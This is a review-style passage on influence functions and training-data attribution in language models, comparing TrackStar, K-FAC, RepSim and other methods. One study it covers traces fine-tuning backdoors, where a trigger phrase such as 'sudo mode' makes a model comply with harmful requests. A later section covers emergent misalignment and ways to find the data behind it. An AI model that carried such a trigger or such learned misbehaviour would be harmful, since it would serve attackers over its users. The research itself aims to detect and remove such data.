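Li and colleagues have since studied a larger model than the 52-billion-weight one Grosse and colleagues used. They scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for their influence on Apertus-70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights. The preparation took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 processors, nearly all of it to compute and compress the gradients, which took up 334 to 1,335 GiB when saved. After that, scoring 1,000 queries took 4 to 14 minutes. The search was easier than the one Grosse and colleagues ran, because fine-tuning data is a tiny part of what a language model learns from.

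| Model | Weights | Scored with | Check on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | EK-FAC, LoGRA, LoRIF | Retraining |
| Anthropic's smallest | 810 million | EK-FAC | PBRF, five queries |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 billion | LoGRA, LoRIF | One extra training step |
| Anthropic's largest | 52 billion | EK-FAC | Neither retraining nor PBRF |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | LoGRA, LoRIF | One extra training step |

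Li and colleagues trained the two open models for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the query's answer became more likely. This shows that training on the examples can make the answer more likely, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

LoRIF was also tested on GPT-2 small by removing groups of training sequences and retraining with three seeds. Removing the 1% of sequences that LoRIF ranked highest for a query raised the query's perplexity by 2.9 on average, while removing the lowest 1% reduced it by 0.7. The test covered only ten queries.

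The closest thing to a retraining test on a model with billions of weights is Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment with Gemma-2B, in which the existing methods did no better than chance. The good results on GPT-2 small may therefore not hold for a model 400 times its size. Ilyas and Engstrom tested on a single seed, so their experiment doesn't prove that the scores for larger models are wrong.

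## Whether the documents found explain a language model's behaviour, 2022–2026

Suppose a language model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". Some training documents state this fact. Others made the model more likely to answer "USA", and these might include pages about American colleges that never mention Carleton. Influence functions are meant to find the documents that affected the answer, but readers often expect documents that state the fact.

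*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data, several trillion tokens, in real time. A match shows where the model could have learned the words, but not that the document affected the output, because the model might have given the same answer without it.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They taught a model facts it had previously got wrong, so that they would know the right examples in advance.

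They used Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they express, blanked out one of the names in each fact and fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual language model, to fill the gap. For each test question, every method ranked the sentences that state the fact, mixed with the 100 best BM25 matches, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages the scores for all questions. A question scores 1 if the highest-ranked correct sentence is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on.

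BM25, which doesn't use the model, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776. TracIn reached only 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, even after Akyürek and colleagues had tuned its settings. It reached 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining, even though these came before the fine-tuning that taught the facts. TracIn's scores may therefore partly reflect similar wording. But mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model may already have partly learned some of the facts.

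This is an example of saturation. If a model already answers a question confidently, the gradient is near zero, leaving little to trace. Akyürek and colleagues avoided the problem by using invented facts about entities that appear under several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". On these facts, TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1, while BM25 reached 0.877. BM25's lead on real facts therefore probably depended in part on questions and sentences sharing the same names.

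### TrackStar

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied fact tracing to pretraining. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights on two passes through English C4, a web collection of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For the largest model, their method, TrackStar, scored every passage without first using a text search to narrow the candidates.

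1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all weights except the token embeddings. For a query, count only the loss on the answer.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser already estimates during training.
3. Shrink the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Correct for curvature, estimated from the gradients of both training passages and queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of anything they all share, such as the wording of the question.
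5. Scale each result to length 1, then take the dot product of the passage's and the query's.

The saved gradients took up 87 TB. The scaling in step 5 made the most difference. Without the curvature correction, a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for 39.3% of questions. Removing the scaling too reduced this to 1.5%, because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients.

Chang and colleagues also tested TRAK, which Park and colleagues had applied to the mT5 benchmark. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when it searched for the right sentences among about 300 others, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million. Success with a few hundred candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a pretraining corpus.

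For 5,415 facts, Chang and colleagues measured how often the top ten results included a passage stating the fact. They also measured influence directly, by training the finished model for one extra step on a single retrieved passage and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change over the top ten.

| Ranking | Wikipedia sentences, fact found | Wikipedia sentences, change in probability | C4, fact found | C4, change in probability |
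|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the model. They even had more effect than sentences known to state the fact.

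This comparison favours TrackStar, which chooses passages by a quantity closely related to the effect of one small training step. The result still shows that heavily compressed gradients can predict the effect of a real training step in a model with 8 billion weights. It doesn't show which passages taught the model the fact, because a passage that did so early in pretraining may have almost no gradient by the end.

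### Influential passages that don't state the fact

For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched a name in the fact. For the model's answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess. Other results look like noise, such as an advertisement for a comics podcast that was the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded.

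Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because the question had more than one correct answer. For Ricky Gervais, for example, the model answered "actor", while the answer in the dataset was "comedian". Many more of the passages only partly matched the names, which suggests the model was guessing from associations.

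Influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer. Similarly, Grosse and colleagues found that the influential sequences for larger models matched the query more in meaning than in wording. But the largest model in Chang and colleagues' study answered only 32.4% of the full dataset's questions correctly, so it is hard to know how far the trend continues.

Language models may draw on training data differently for reasoning questions than for factual ones. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) compared factual questions with three simple mathematical tasks, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining data. Each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents, while in the mathematical tasks a document often had a similar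 influence on different questions of the same type. The highest-ranked documents for these tasks often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures rather than looking up answers.

Similar influence across questions could also come from their shared wording, which is why TrackStar corrects for it. The contents of the top documents make the procedural explanation more plausible. Removing such documents and retraining would be a more convincing test, but it is hardly feasible for a model with 35 billion weights.

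### Tests on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, answered their question mostly in the negative. (They are a different team from the one that developed LoRIF.) They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, using LoRA, and then tried to trace outputs to training examples of the same kind in three tasks:

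- **Harmful data:** 20 examples of harmful requests and answers, mixed with harmless ones.
- **Classes:** sentences labelled with one of five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, and ten kinds of arithmetic problem.
- **Backdoors:** examples containing a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

They tested two influence functions, DataInf and LiSSA, and the plain dot product of gradients. The baseline, RepSim, compares the model's internal representations of the query and the training example, without gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind, in per cent. The gradient columns give the best result from the three gradient-based methods.

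| Task | Llama 2, gradients | Llama 2, RepSim | Mistral, gradients | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of examples | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful data, 8% of examples | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
| Sentence transformations | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| One trigger | 73.0 | 100 | 82.0 | 100 |
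| Five triggers | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

Because 8% of the data was harmful, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so the gradient methods did no better than chance on Llama 2. RepSim also missed most of the harmful examples on Mistral, where its top 20 contained 16.1% of the 20 harmful examples, or about three.

RepSim is good at finding examples similar to the query, but an example of the same kind isn't necessarily the one that affected the output. To check this, Li, Zhao and colleagues retrained the models on only the examples that each method had selected. The examples selected by RepSim produced better models for emotions and sentence transformations, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. The retraining is better evidence than the table, but it tests how useful the examples are for training, not whether removing them would change a particular output.

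### Three explanations for the failure

Li, Zhao and colleagues first blame the approximation of the inverse Hessian. They argue that LoRA models have low-rank Hessians, with curvature in only a few directions, so damping makes the inverse nearly the same in every direction. Influence functions then give nearly the same results as the plain dot product, because the curvature correction has almost no effect.

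Low rank alone doesn't guarantee this. Damping hides differences in curvature only where the curvature is much smaller than the damping, and the gradients may lie mostly in directions where the curvature is larger. Correcting for curvature clearly helped on GPT-2 in the LoRIF experiments.

Their second explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach a stable minimum. The accuracy of influence scores fluctuated between fine-tuning checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high. This fits earlier findings about incomplete training, but it doesn't show that better convergence would fix the scores.

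The third is that changes in weights needn't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its weights by a distance of 0.13 and changed the share of harmful requests it complied with by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights just as far but changed that share by 90.71 points. Li, Zhao and colleagues consider this the most fundamental problem, but their measurement leaves out the direction of the change. An influence function multiplies the estimated change in weights by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length in different directions can have very different predicted effects.

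A simpler explanation may be that the paper's formula doesn't scale gradients to equal length, which was essential for TrackStar. The LiSSA and dot-product rankings both attributed an answer about insider trading to a text explaining linear regression, and scaling might remove irrelevant results like this.

These failures don't carry over directly to pretraining. Fine-tuning often brings out abilities that a model already has, and the 20 harmful examples probably reduced Llama 2's refusals more than they added to its knowledge. Pretraining teaches facts and grammar from scratch, usually through many documents. LoRA may also make the curvature problem worse than it is when all the weights are trained. But tracing behaviour to pretraining documents is harder in other ways, since each document has less effect and there are far more to search.

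### Removing a property and retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test on pretraining. They object that earlier studies, including those by Chang and by Ruis, hadn't isolated the property that influential documents were supposed to explain. Their own test has three steps:

1. Find all the training sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact.
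2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores for the first model and check whether the top-ranked sentences have the property.

The researchers used GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text. Common Corpus contained too few of the facts they wanted to test, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared three approximations: TrackStar, K-FAC and GradSim, which compares compressed gradients without correcting for curvature. All three used gradients scaled to equal length. To save computation, they scored only a sample of five million sentences, adding the sentences about a fact when they tested it.

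Each grammar query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability. With the largest corpus, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 54.0% on negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation. Accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5% on word order in questions, and also fell to about chance on "himself" and "herself". The model still did well only on sentences beginning "There are", perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

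Facts were much harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and also sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the full text answered 261 facts correctly that the model trained on the reduced text got wrong, and these figures imply that the reverse was true for about 160. One reason for these gains is that the test is multiple choice, so removing mentions of "Warsaw" can help a model choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

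Step 2 is therefore a weaker check than it seems. If the two models' answers were unrelated, about a third of the question pairs would pass by chance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed, so some of the queries they kept may reflect the randomness of training rather than the missing sentences.

### What the three approximations found

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences by subtracting each one's influence on the incorrect version of a query from its influence on the correct version. The table shows the highest share of top-ten sentences with the target property for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus and on Wikipedia.

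| Property | Correct and incorrect examples | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
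| Facts, Common Corpus | – | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did slightly better on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. This supports using a curvature correction. Over the whole sample, sentences with the property usually had a higher average score than those without it. The exceptions were reflexive pronouns with K-FAC and GradSim, and negative polarity items with GradSim.

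BM25's perfect result on reflexive pronouns is less impressive than it looks, because the two versions of a query differ only in a word like "himself", and subtracting one from the other leaves BM25 to find sentences that contain that word. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. If the choice is between France and Germany, it finds any sentence about France, whether or not the sentence states the fact.

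Someone investigating a real answer usually has no incorrect version to subtract. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct version, the rankings stayed similar for facts, question word order and "There are", but they needed the subtraction to find the right sentences for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items.

Training on more text didn't consistently help. K-FAC found reflexive pronouns much more often in the models trained on less text, while the amount of text made only a modest difference for the other grammatical properties. Many apparent misses were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun.

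For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both. Scaling the gradients to equal length keeps long passages from dominating, but it gives too much weight to very short ones, and 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In larger models, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues found documents that state the fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

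### Removing the indirect evidence

A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" is a miss only if it didn't help the model learn. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by removing sentences that had high influence scores but didn't contain the construction being tested. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena with five models of about 67 million weights, trained on Wikipedia.

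For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences of this kind, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. They then measured accuracy on sentence pairs not used to compute influence. For every model and phenomenon, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences with the highest BM25 scores reduced accuracy less than removing the most influential ones.

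Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. The removed sentences shared more of the phenomenon's structure than random sentences did, but not much more of the test pairs' vocabulary.

This is some of the best evidence that influence functions find training text that matters in pretraining, so Sindlinger and colleagues' percentages probably understate how many useful sentences the methods found. But the evidence concerns very large groups of sentences in small models, and the biggest drops were generally for phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

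### Agreement between methods

Two methods that both measure what affected an output should rank the training data similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on five datasets and had each method score 1,000 documents for each model and dataset.

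They compared how the methods ranked the documents, how similar the documents were in each method's representations, and how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another would rank higher. Methods based on the same source of information usually had similar representations, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Methods based on different sources agreed little, and this pattern was much the same across models. Guessing would make the predictions 50% accurate, and they were consistently more than 75% accurate only between methods that shared a source. Between sources, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%.

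Schoenegger and Roth found high prediction accuracy but low rank correlation, which they interpret as agreement about pairs of documents without agreement about the whole ranking. That can't be quite right, because they drew the pairs at random from the whole ranking. Their predictor uses only the difference between two scores and is fitted separately for each query, so it can learn to reverse the order. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 or −0.5. If one method reverses another's order for some queries, the predictor can be accurate even though the average correlation is near zero.

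Low agreement between methods makes it risky to use one in place of another, for instance by narrowing the candidates with BM25 before computing influence, though it doesn't show which method is right. BM25 scores often reflected repeated instructions in the prompts, while gradients and embeddings tended to group documents that called for similar kinds of answer.

### Influence on a concept

One reason for irrelevant results may be that influence functions explain an exact string of words, when the user wants to understand a general behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction v in the activity of one layer. If a(x) is that layer's activity on query x, then

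influence of z on the concept ≈ gradient of (v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient is taken with respect to the weights, as in an ordinary influence function. The training example's half of the formula stays the same, so the calculation takes about as long. Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients:

Projection Difference = v · (activity on the training answer − activity on the model's own answer)

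Vector Filter = v · activity on the training answer

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter.

They tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on datasets of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. They used directions for "evil" and sycophancy, removed the examples that each method ranked highest or lowest, and retrained. Another language model then scored the behaviour from 0 to 100.

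Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered these scores. Training on only the most influential 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on all the data and about 10 after training on a selected subset. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

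The results were different for OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Vector Filter doesn't estimate how an example would change the model's weights, so recognising undesirable text seems to have been enough here.
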